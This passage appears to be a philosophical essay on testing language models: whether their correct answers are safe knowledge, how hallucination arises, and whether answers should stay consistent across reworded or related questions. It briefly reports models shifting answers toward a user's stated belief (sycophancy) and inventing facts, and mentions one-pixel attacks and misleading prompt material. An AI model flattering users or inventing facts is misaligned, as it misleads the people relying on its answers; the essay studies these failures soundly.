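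The two tasks differ in how many chances the model has to make a mistake. Long multiplication takes 4 single-digit products for two-digit numbers and 49 for seven-digit numbers. If a model gets each product right 99 percent of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes, it will be right about 96 percent of the time on the short task and 61 percent on the long one, even though it uses the same method for both. A model that has memorised 12 × 13, however, isn't using this method for that problem.

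A sibling question should count against an answer only if the weakness it reveals could also have affected that answer. Sofia's plastic orange did not count against her belief that the bowl was on the table, although she used the same eyesight for both. A model that never checks for divisibility by 7 when deciding whether a number is prime has skipped a step it needed for both 91 and 97, so its failure on 91 should count against its answer on 97. But losing track of digits in a very long calculation should not count against its answer to 12 × 13, which involves few digits.

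### What is the basis of a model's answer?

To apply Pritchard's or Hirvelä's condition, the tester has to decide what two answers must share to have the same basis. The broadest plausible choice is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that the model uses to compute every answer. If sharing weights is enough, all the model's answers have the same basis, and the tester should vary the instructions and settings as well as the questions. A company can also replace the weights without renaming the product, and results for the old weights may then no longer apply.

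Most services add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. For example, an instruction to reply in one word may stop a model from working through the possible divisors of 97. A tester who counts the system prompt as part of the basis can keep it fixed, but the results then hold only for services that use the same prompt.

With sampling switched off, a model that is only slightly more likely to answer yes than no will answer yes every time, so the test doesn't show how close it came to answering no. A tester who wants to know how safe users are should therefore use the same settings as users and ask each question several times.

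Some models can also use tools, such as a short program that they write and run. A program can determine whether 97 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because every composite number below 121 is divisible by at least one of these. The program calculates the answer rather than recalling it, so even if the weights are the same, a model that calls 91 prime from memory gives little reason to doubt the program's answer about 97. But testers often don't control when a model uses a tool, so they need a record of which answers came from one.

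Finally, many models write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes that 97 is prime because it is odd. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for 91, which is 7 × 13. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares correct actions that come with incorrect explanations to Gettier's cases of lucky true belief. If the written reasoning is part of the basis for the answer, the tester can read it and choose similar questions for which it would lead to a false answer.

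However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, and an odd step does not always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the task, and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. y affects the calculation, but the report is correct for every combination of x and y. A flaw in the reasoning is therefore a reason to test the model on the siblings and see whether the flaw leads to wrong answers.

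### Pritchard's argument against trusting generative AI

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (August 2026), Pritchard applies his own account to generative AI. He accepts that these systems are usually right but denies that anyone can gain knowledge just by trusting them.

The argument depends on a difference between reliability and safety. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, yet nobody should trust it. He thinks beliefs can also be reliable without being safe. A woman who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, since newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

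Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe, citing two kinds of failure. The first is that it makes up facts and sometimes supports them with sources that don't exist. When a user objects, it usually withdraws the claim at once, which suggests to him that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. Training makes true answers the default, but the system has no concern for truth, so it can easily produce false ones too. The second is that generative AI may describe one image accurately and fail completely on another that looks identical to a human.

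Pritchard limits his conclusion to current systems and to users whose only basis for a belief is that the AI produced it. A user who checks the answer can still gain knowledge. For example, someone who reads that 97 is prime and then tries dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 no longer depends on the model.

Indifference to truth can't be enough to make a source unsafe, since people learn from calculators, which have no concern for truth. Pritchard also discusses Lackey's example of a teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it well. He agrees that her pupils should rely on the information she gives them, though he would not call her trustworthy. The case against generative AI therefore has to rest on how easily it makes errors.

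The evidence from images is weaker than it looks. Pritchard cites *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which shows that changing a single pixel in a picture can make a program mislabel it. The programs were image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, not generative AI. The researchers had to search for the right pixel and colour, trying up to about 40,000 changes per picture. On a large set of ordinary photographs, they succeeded for 16 percent of the pictures and found no single pixel that worked for the rest, so the risk of error varied from picture to picture even under deliberate attack.

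Vandenburgh had argued in 2023 that such attacks undermine knowledge only where someone is likely to carry them out. People can know that they are looking at a zebra even though a determined trickster could paint a mule to look like one. On this view, whether a system's correct answers are safe depends on where people use it. Vandenburgh describes a program that detects Covid in X-rays but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its correct diagnoses can be safe in a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

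Nikolaj Pedersen took a position closer to Pritchard's in a February 2026 talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference*. He used the research on image attacks to argue that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe and so are not knowledge. A claim about many beliefs is easier to defend than one about generative AI as a whole, because it allows for subjects on which errors are remote possibilities.

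Some of the evidence about text supports Pritchard more strongly. Xu and colleagues found that misleading material in the prompt can make a model wrongly answer questions it otherwise gets right every time. A user whose prompt might easily contain such material is not safe from error, even if the model seems consistent without it.

### Does ease of error depend on the question?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Pritchard cites, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. Models seldom make such mistakes about facts that appear often in their training text, which is a reason to judge subjects separately.

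The study explains the difference by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a true statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model that produces only true statements could also be used to judge them well, so poor judgement implies errors in what it produces. For a model that has only learned to imitate text, and has had no further training, the result is

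error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ is one measure of how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also small, a model that misjudges 10 percent of birthday statements must get nearly 20 percent of the birthdays it produces wrong. For yes-or-no questions, which have one wrong answer for each right one, V/E is 1, so this formula gives no useful minimum error rate and Kalai and colleagues need a separate result.

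Birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20 percent of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already distinguished such arbitrary facts from facts that follow from rules. For example, a model could work out whether 97 is prime without having read the answer. But models can still get such questions wrong. The letter D appears once in "DEEPSEEK", but when asked to count it in ten separate attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3.

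The same study argues that models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. Declining to answer can make a model's answers safer, because a case in which nobody forms a belief does not count against safety. If a model declined to answer questions about obscure birthdays, its remaining answers about birthdays would be safer, even if it had learned nothing new.

Average accuracy doesn't show which answers are easy to get wrong. Suppose models A and B both answer 99 percent of questions correctly. Model A has a 1 percent chance of error on every question, while model B is always right on 99 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest. Model A resembles the flawed parachute, but most of model B's answers are secure. If a tester asks each question ten times, model A will get about 90 percent of the questions right all ten times, and model B 99 percent.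 A tester can see this difference over many questions, but can't tell with much confidence which kind of model gave ten correct answers to a single question.

Real models seem to combine both patterns. In the study by Lauriola and colleagues, Mixtral answered some questions correctly in every wording and others in only some wordings. A single verdict on all of Mixtral's answers would hide this difference.

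Pritchard could reply that such tests measure how often errors occur, not how easily they could occur. He counts winning the lottery as an easy possibility, even though a ticket may win only once in many millions of draws. If ease depends so little on frequency, no amount of testing could establish that an answer is safe. Vandenburgh suggests instead that an error is a nearby possibility when its probability is above some threshold. That makes safety measurable, but it also seems to make the belief that a ticket is a loser safe, which Pritchard would reject.

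Pritchard's verdict also depends on describing the basis broadly. Bogardus argues in *Knowledge Under Threat* that knowledge does not require safety. His counterexample is a working clock that might easily have been broken, but Pritchard considers only cases in which the clock works. By the same rule, only cases in which a model works properly would be relevant to its answer about 97, yet Pritchard's article on AI describes the basis simply as the information coming from generative AI. Pritchard might defend the difference by pointing out that a broken clock has a fault, whereas a model produces true and invented answers by the same kind of computation. That defense is reasonable where true and invented answers do arise in the same way, but it is less convincing for an answer that the model got by running a program.

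Test results could give a user a reason beyond trust to believe a model's answer. A tester can ask about all 90 two-digit numbers, wording each question several ways. If the model makes no mistakes, a user who knows this has evidence about exactly the kind of question she is asking, and Pritchard allows that a user with independent support can have knowledge. Someone who asks the same model for an obscure birthday can't rely on that result.

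Other philosophers have described ways of learning from a model that do not treat it as a believer. At the UC Irvine conference, John Greco compared several accounts, including ones that treat the AI as an instrument or as part of a group, and suggested that different accounts may suit different technologies. Ted Mark proposed that a model reports what an expert would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing an answer if the expert is an authority on the subject and asserts it, the model reports this reliably, and the user has good reason to think so. Hila (2025) similarly holds in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can reliably pass on information that people have justified elsewhere, but cannot reflect on the justification.

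### Knowledge without safety

A tester who claims that the model itself knows something also needs a definition of knowledge that applies to models. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions from philosophy, none of which centers on safety. They also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists to compare the two groups' preferred definitions and their views on whether a language model can really know anything.

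The simplest definition of knowledge is true belief. A model counts as having a belief only if it also accepts what follows from that belief. To know that 97 is prime, a model would have to answer "Is 97 prime?" correctly in other wordings and also deny that 7 divides 97. A number has endlessly many non-divisors, so a tester can check only a sample of them.

The traditional definition adds that the belief must be justified. A tester could ask the model to show why 97 is prime, and would reject "because it is odd" even if the model answered every question about 97 correctly. Another definition, drawing on J. L. Austin, connects knowledge with successful prediction. Here the tester would check whether the model can use the fact, for instance to work out that 97 identical tiles cannot form a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column.

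The remaining two accounts depend on more than the model's answers. Williamson holds that knowledge is a basic state that can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. For a model, this might mean that its knowledge is stored separately from everything else it can produce. Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge in terms of intellectual virtue, so the belief has to come from something like a motive to reach the truth. Answers to paraphrases and siblings could be evidence that a model doesn't meet either account, but a researcher would have to examine how the model works inside to show that it does.

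## Should an answer stay the same under every rewording?

Anyone testing a model on reworded questions has to decide whether the answer's exact text, its substance, or only its correctness should stay the same. These standards are easy to confuse, but a model can meet one and fail another.

### Text, substance and correctness

A program can easily check whether two answers have identical text, but this is a poor test of whether they agree. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 97 composite?" has given identical answers that contradict each other.

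Two responses agree in substance when they give the same answer to the question, even in different words. People usually mean this when they talk about consistency. Two responses can both be right, or both be wrong, without agreeing in substance. If a user asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model might answer 11 under one wording and 17 under another, and both would be right. Qwen2.5-3B's answers "film" and "English" also differed in substance, and both were wrong.

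Requiring only that average accuracy stay the same is an even weaker standard. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer multiple-choice questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet the systems changed their answers on 8 to 23 percent of items. This can happen if about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, or if one wrong answer replaces another. A hospital that compared the systems only by accuracy wouldn't notice these changes, even though a patient's diagnosis could depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

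### The case for a stable answer

When a question has one correct answer, a model's answer should stay the same in substance under every paraphrase, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the wording.

There is also a practical argument for consistency. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently because of their dialect, their cultural background or how well they know the language. If the answer depends on the phrasing, some groups may get worse answers than others, and users have to learn how to phrase questions to get good ones. Someone who asks only once cannot notice the problem.

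Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the demand in a general form that also covers sibling questions. The tester chooses a relation R between two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a relation S that should hold between the outputs, y₁ and y₂, whenever R holds between the inputs. The pair then gets a score:

φ = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) holds and S(y₁, y₂) does not, and φ = 0 otherwise.

For paraphrases, the relation R between two inputs is "asks the same question", and the relation S between their outputs is "gives the same answer". If f(x) is the model's answer to x, and g rewords x without changing the question, then f(g(x)) should equal f(x). Other changes to the input should change the answer in a predictable way, so that f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer. For example, if g turns "What is 12 × 13?" into "What is 12 × 14?", then g′ adds 12, and an answer of 156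 should become 168.

The same scheme applies when the prompt reveals what the user believes. Adding "I think it's Milan" to a question about Italy's capital should not change the answer. Models often shift towards the user's view, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models for consistency, but not perfect consistency. A model trained only to avoid contradictions might learn to say very little, and one that ignores context would do badly on tasks where context matters. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment.

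### When the answer should change

The wording of a question can suggest who is asking. "What does a beta blocker do?" probably comes from someone without medical training, and "What is the mechanism of action of beta-adrenergic antagonists?" from someone with it. The first person needs to know that the drug slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The second wants to know which receptors it blocks. A test should let the answers differ in vocabulary and detail, as long as they don't contradict each other and each includes what its reader needs. It should still require both to be accurate, because a model that made more mistakes when answering beginners would be unfair in the way Faghih and colleagues describe.

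Some rewordings add a false presupposition. "Why is 91 prime?" wrongly assumes that 91 is prime, so the model should reject the assumption and say that 91 is not prime. For "Is 91 prime?", a plain "no" is enough. The tester should write a separate reference answer for each question and check that the model gives the same verdict on 91 both times. A model that answers "no" to the second question but explains why 91 is prime in reply to the first has failed, even though each reply fits the form of its question.

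A rewording can also settle something the original question left open. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" doesn't name a sport. Spain won the women's football tournament that year, South Africa the men's rugby and Australia the men's cricket. A test should accept any of these answers or a request for clarification. "Which rugby team won the men's World Cup in 2023?" has only one correct answer, South Africa. A tester who treats the two questions as paraphrases and uses "South Africa" as the reference answer for both will mark "Spain" wrong on the first, though it is a reasonable answer.

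Questions of opinion, such as "Should voting be compulsory?", have no reference answer. A model may reasonably raise different arguments when the wording changes. But if it answers yes both to this question and to "Should people be free not to vote?", it has contradicted itself. The test should require the model to take the same position, or consistently decline to take one, whichever side the wording favours. This standard is looser than the one for facts, so testers should report results for factual and opinion questions separately.

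Uncertainty can make answers to related questions look inconsistent too. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, uses a lottery example in which Susie holds 450 of 1,000 tickets and 550 other people hold one each. Asked whether Susie will win, a sensible person says no, since her chance is only 45 percent. Asked who will win, the same person may say Susie, since each other person's chance is 0.1 percent. Mandelkern leaves open whether this pattern is a mistake about probabilities.

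A model could do the same if it gives "Greek" a probability of 45 percent and spreads the rest over many other languages. It may then answer "Greek" when asked which language a text is in, and "no" when asked whether the text is in Greek. One of these answers must be false, but both come from the same probabilities. A tester should therefore not count changing an open-ended question to a yes-or-no question as a mere rewording.

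### Belief relative to a question

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in "-mt". Many people can't think of one, yet they would confirm at once that "dreamt" is a word, and they can spell it. They have the information but can't use it to answer the first question.

Elga and Rayo compare this to a phone book sorted by name. The book lists who has each number, but a reader who starts with a number might have to look through every entry to find its owner. They also describe Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Pres and colleagues mention a similar one-way failure in language models, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn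 "B is A".

Elga and Rayo use an access table to describe such cases. Each row pairs a situation that calls for information with the information the person can immediately use there. The rows must be narrow enough to predict what the person does, but broad enough to describe it systematically. If a model needs a separate row for every paraphrase, the table only lists its outputs, and saying that the model has the information explains nothing.

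Other philosophers treat belief as relative to a question. The standard model represents a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds compatible with them. It implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, avoids this by using the question to divide the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. A person can then access only the beliefs that can be stated by combining these groups.

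Mandelkern illustrates the idea with Robert Stalnaker's example of an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler did it and has never considered the chauffeur. The detective has an answer to "Did the butler do it?", but that question groups together all the worlds in which the butler is innocent, whether or not the chauffeur is guilty. So he has no accessible belief that the chauffeur is innocent, even though the chauffeur's innocence follows from what he believes, provided that only one person did it.

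*Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) extends this approach to people's actions. On Hoek's account, a belief is an answer to a particular question, and it guides the choices that raise that question. "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" and "Which English words end in '-mt'?" have different sets of possible answers, so a person can have an answer to the first but not the second. Hoek objects that Elga and Rayo make the link between belief and action too loose. If beliefs guided people only under separately listed conditions, it would be hard to explain why we can infer so much from behaviour, for instance that a man calmly drinking his tea doesn't think it is poisoned.

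Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's account still credits people with too many beliefs. Suppose Chip knows that the security code on his bank card is 107. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" also settles whether the code is prime, so Hoek's rules imply that Chip believes it is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime, though he may never have worked this out.

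Yalcin had raised a related worry about his own account. Four independent yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and a person who has settled all four accepts one of them. On Yalcin's account, every set of combinations that includes this one counts as something the person accessibly believes. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, such sets, which seems far too many.

A different objection comes from cases where the question stays the same but the circumstances change. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, suggest that Chip might recognise his code in a multiple-choice list but be unable to fill it in on a blank line, or might forget it when loud music is playing. They conclude that belief depends on circumstances in general, much as a struck match lights only if there is oxygen.

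This objection applies directly to paraphrases. Paraphrases express the same question, so on Yalcin's and Hoek's accounts, anyone who has the answer under one wording has it under the other. Although question-relative belief can explain why a person or a model can spell "dreamt" but can't find a word ending in "-mt", it can't explain why Qwen2.5-3B answered "Greek" to one wording and "English" to a paraphrase. Elga and Rayo's situations and Kipper and colleagues' circumstances can fit that case, but partly because they could fit almost any pattern of answers.

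### Does human inconsistency excuse a model's?

People sometimes give different answers to wordings that describe the same facts. Kipper and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the first programme.

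Some of the difference may come from participants who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two wordings were not quite equivalent. But if the participants understood the outcomes as the same, many of their choices depended on the description. That is a reason to trust those choices less, and it would be strange to treat it as a reason to trust a model more. People who consult a model want to know the answer, and it doesn't help them that a person might have made a similar mistake.

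The memory examples offer an excuse for some failures but not others. People who can't think of "dreamt" usually say so, and Jack groans and scratches his head but doesn't give a false name. He is like a model that answers one wording and declines to answer another. His case is a weaker excuse for a model that confidently answers "English" when the correct answer is "Greek".

The variation in people's answers does show that one failure is weak evidence of complete ignorance. Jack knows more about his neighbour than a stranger who has never heard her name, but he can use that knowledge only in some situations. Knowledge can also be limited because it covers only part of an answer. In an example of Hoek's, Juliet remembers only the first six digits of Romeo's ten-digit phone number. That leaves 10,000 of the ten billion possible numbers, so she still can't call him.

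A tester can record both kinds of limit by noting which wordings a model answers correctly and how close its wrong answers are to the correct ones. How well the model must do depends on its use. For example, Jack remembers well enough to address a letter to Beatrice Ogden, but not to greet her by name at her door.

### Consistency without a reference answer

A model may give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, so consistency can't establish that an answer is true. But inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model answers ten wordings of a question about a date, giving 1912 six times and 1913 four times. At most one of these dates is correct, so at least four of the answers are wrong. If a question has only one correct answer, and the model's most common answer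 accounts for a share m of the wordings, its accuracy on that question is at most m. The average of m over many such questions is an upper limit on mean accuracy. It doesn't give a lower limit, because the most common answer may be wrong.

Consistency can also be evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks to see whether stable answers were more often correct. They reported the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they scored consistency by agreement across paraphrases, this probability was 0.84 on arithmetic word problems and 0.77 on short factual questions, but only 0.55 on high-school statistics.

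Repeating the original wording with sampling switched on did slightly better than paraphrasing on all six benchmarks. This may be because paraphrases can change a question's meaning, a problem that Wu and colleagues mention. Their method adds a neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, they wrote that artists can release an EP in any year of their careers, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They compared 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. This method scored between 0.60 and 0.92, while the models' own statements of confidence were close to chance.

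Consistency can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well without giving the probability that an answer is right. On the short factual questions, the paraphrase scores differed from the actual share of correct answers by 41 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues say that methods like this one often give inflated assessments on that benchmark, so an answer with 90 percent agreement could have much less than a 90 percent chance of being correct.

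Testing for consistency is most useful when reference answers are hard to get or do not exist yet, as with forecasts. If an expert has time to check only some of a model's answers, the ones that vary most between wordings are a good place to start. The expert should also check a sample of the stable answers, since some may be wrong under every wording.

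## When do two prompts ask the same or a similar question?

Before testing a model on similar questions, a tester has to decide what "similar" means. Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we specify how they are alike. In one of his examples, an onlooker at an airport compares bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

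Whether two questions count as similar depends on what the tester wants to learn. "Is 97 prime?" is about the same property as "Is 91 prime?" and the same number as "Is 97 odd?". A tester needs the question about 91 to learn whether a model can recognise primes, and the question about odd numbers to learn what the model can tell users about 97.

To judge similarity by counting shared properties, we still have to choose which properties to count. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. For example, four questions form 16 possible groups, including the empty group and the group of all four, and any two of the questions appear together in exactly 4 of them. By that count, "Is 97 prime?" is as similar to a question about the weather as it is to "Is 97 a prime number?"

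Amos Tversky's 1977 model of similarity shows where the choices come in. It describes each thing by a list of features and compares the lists:

similarity of a to b = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how much a group of features matters. The formula adds for features that a and b share and subtracts for features that only one has. Anyone using it still has to choose the features and set the weights θ, α and β. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a, which is the kind of one-way relation that Dutant and Rosenkranz suggested for beliefs.

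### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

Some of the ways questions can be alike have exact definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question offers a choice among its possible answers, but he gave no clear test for what counts as a possible answer. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, possible replies include "Paul is coming", "only Paul and Nina are coming" and "some girls from my class are coming". Hamblin's theory counts only the first as an answer, without a clear reason for excluding the others.

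Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, used complete answers instead. "Only Paul and Nina are coming" is a complete answer to "Who is coming?" because it settles, for every person, whether they are coming. Exactly one complete answer is true in each possible world, so the complete answers divide the possible worlds into groups that don't overlap. This division is called a partition. Yalcin's account of belief uses the same kind of division.

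We can use partitions to define how two questions are related. Question Q₁ is at least as fine as question Q₂ if every complete answer to Q₁ implies a complete answer to Q₂. If Q₂ is also at least as fine as Q₁, they are the same question. Otherwise, Q₁ is finer and Q₂ is coarser. Two questions overlap if neither is at least as fine as the other, but some answer to one rules out some answer to the other. The table applies these definitions to questions about the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

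| Relation to the original | Example | Complete answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In which month was Ada Lovelace born? | 12 | December |
| Same question | What was Ada Lovelace's birth month? | 12 | December |
| Finer | On which day of the year was Ada Lovelace born? | 366 | 10 December |
| Coarser | Was Ada Lovelace born in December? | 2 | Yes |
| Overlapping | What was Ada Lovelace's star sign? | 12 | Sagittarius |
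| Same subject matter, no overlap | Was Ada Lovelace born in the first half of a month? | 2 | Yes |
| Unrelated | In which city was Ada Lovelace born? | One for each city | London |

What a tester can expect of the answers depends on how the questions are related. Anyone who knows a person's birthday can work out the birth month, so a model that answers "10 December" and "November" has contradicted itself. Someone who knows the month may not know the day, so a wrong answer about the day is weak evidence against a correct answer about the month. A December birthday can fall under Sagittarius or Capricorn, and a Sagittarius birthday can fall in November or December, so neither the month nor the star sign can be worked out from the other. The answers "December" and "Leo" still conflict, because no December birthday falls under Leo.

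David Lewis also used partitions to define subject matters. On his account, two possible worlds belong to the same group if they are exactly alike with respect to the subject. If the subject is Lovelace's birthday, each group contains the worlds in which she was born on a particular day of the year. A question falls under this subject if the day determines its answer, which is true of every question in the table except the one about the city. Goodman's point applies here too, because any two questions share a subject if it is broad enough, such as Lovelace's whole life. The tester therefore has to say which subject the questions should share.

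Stephen Yablo's account allows the groups to overlap. He takes the subject of a statement to include the different ways in which it can be true or false. "Lovelace was born in December or in London" is true in two ways at once, because she was born in London in December. Everyday questions often have overlapping answers too. Someone who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" usually needs the name of one shop, and any of several would do. A partition fits better if the person wants a full list. Rewording the question as "Which shops sell Italian newspapers?" can therefore turn a request for one shop into a request for all of them.

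### What partitions leave out

Mathematical questions cause the most trouble for the definition above. In every possible world, 97 is prime and 12 × 13 is 156. "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 12 × 13 equal to 156?" therefore both put all worlds into a single group, so by that definition they are the same question. Paige's lucky belief about 12 × 13 was safe because it is true in every possible world.

Some linguists represent questions in more detail. Manfred Krifka pairs an incomplete statement with the things that can complete it, so "Which student called?" becomes "x called" paired with the students. This separates "Which numbers are prime?" from "Which numbers are even?", because 3 makes the first statement true and the second false. It still doesn't separate "What is 12 × 13?" from "What is 157 − 1?" if statements are sets of possible worlds, because 156 makes both statements necessarily true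 and any other number makes both impossible. A language model could easily get one right and the other wrong.

For mathematics, a tester can instead require that anyone who understands the words of both questions can see that they mean the same thing. "Does 97 have exactly two positive divisors?" passes as a rewording of "Is 97 prime?" because it only replaces "prime" with its definition. "Does 97 divide 96! + 1?", where 96! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 96, does not pass. By Wilson's theorem, a whole number n above 1 divides (n − 1)! + 1 if and only if n is prime, so the correct answer is again yes. But many people who know that 97 is prime have never heard of the theorem, and a model that fails this question may still correctly answer whether 97 is prime.

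Partitions also don't capture the form of an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "Is the door open?" with "Is the door open or closed?". The two questions have the same complete answers, but "yes" answers only the first. A grading program that looks for "yes" would mark a correct answer to the second as wrong.

One wording can express two questions. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can mean "Does Jones live in any of these countries?" or "Which of them does Jones live in?" In speech, intonation usually shows which one the speaker means, but a written prompt has none. A clear paraphrase of an ambiguous prompt will match only one of the prompt's meanings.

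Questions that begin with "why" often leave out the alternative the speaker has in mind. Suppose Art, a vegan who is allergic to chocolate, ate fruit for dessert. He chose fruit because he is a vegan if the alternative was ice cream, or because of his allergy if it was chocolate. Bas van Fraassen therefore treats a why-question as having three parts: the fact to explain, the alternatives to it, and the kind of reason the speaker wants, such as a cause or a purpose. Rewording "Why did Art eat fruit?" as "Why did Art choose fruit over chocolate?" keeps the fact but adds an alternative, which may change the correct answer.

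"Who was Ada Lovelace?" is even less definite. David Braun holds that any information about a person answers such a question, even that the person was over three inches tall. Others hold that the answer has to identify her in a way that suits the situation. A history teacher may want to hear about her work on Charles Babbage's planned computer, while a genealogist may want to hear that Lord Byron was her father. A tester should replace such a question with a more definite one or write down which facts an answer must include.

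### The same information or the same correct answer?

Researchers who build tests rarely draw partitions. They give the people or programs that check the paraphrases a short criterion, and these criteria differ. Faghih and colleagues require a paraphrase to ask for exactly the same information as the original. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typing errors, extra spaces and other changes to benchmark questions. It requires that the reference answer stay correct and that the prompt still contain the information needed to reach it.

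The criterion in *Brittlebench* is practical because the tester already has the reference answer. It also suits most of the changes in that study, since a typing error seldom turns one sensible question into another. But it is too loose as a general definition of a paraphrase. "Is 89 prime?" has the same reference answer as "Is 97 prime?" and is missing no information. In a multiple-choice benchmark, where the reference answer may be only a letter such as C, a chemistry question can have the same reference answer as a law question.

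The problem remains even if answers must be full sentences. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer, "The cat is on the mat" correctly answers both "Where is the cat?" and "What is on the mat?". The questions differ because their other possible answers differ. "The cat is in the garage" is a possible answer to the first question but not to the second.

The definition by Lauriola and colleagues combines the two criteria. Written as a formula, its condition about correct answers is

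l(q₁, a) = l(q₂, a) for every answer a,

where l is 1 if the answer is correct for the question and −1 if it is not. This is stricter than checking one reference answer. Suppose the original is "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" and the reference answer is 11. If the rewording is "Name a prime number between 10 and 12", the reference answer stays correct. But 17 is now wrong, so the two questions fail the condition. Schaffer's questions show why the condition about information is needed as well.

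The criteria are easy to mix up. Faghih and colleagues asked annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing" and explained that this meant the questions could replace each other without changing the answer. An annotator who took the explanation literally could accept "Which woman won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics?" as a paraphrase of "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?". The answer to both is Marie Curie, but the questions ask for different facts. A language model that writes paraphrases might produce such a pair if it can answer the original question and adds a detail about Curie.

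### Five ways to test for sameness

Word overlap is the easiest measure to compute. Faghih and colleagues count the words that two wordings share and divide by the length of the shorter one. "Did Russia sell Alaska to the United States?" and "Did the United States sell Alaska to Russia?" have an overlap of 1, the highest possible, but the answer to the first is yes and to the second is no, so high overlap is poor evidence that two questions are the same. Low overlap is also poor evidence that they are different. Campese, in *Models and Application of Question Retrieval for Natural Language Processing*, found that a program searching for equivalent questions did much better if it also used the answers stored with them, because the answers connect questions that have few words in common.

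Faghih and colleagues use overlap more suitably, to remove paraphrases that barely change the wording. They keep only those whose overlap with the original is below 0.8. This filter can also remove good paraphrases of short questions. All three words of "Is 97 prime?" appear in "Is 97 a prime number?", so the overlap is 1 and the filter would reject the pair.

Embedding distance takes more of the meaning into account. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. However, one small word or digit can change the answer without changing the topic. "Which of these numbers is prime?" and "Which of these numbers is not prime?" are about the same things, as are "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?", so both pairs will tend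 to get high similarity scores.

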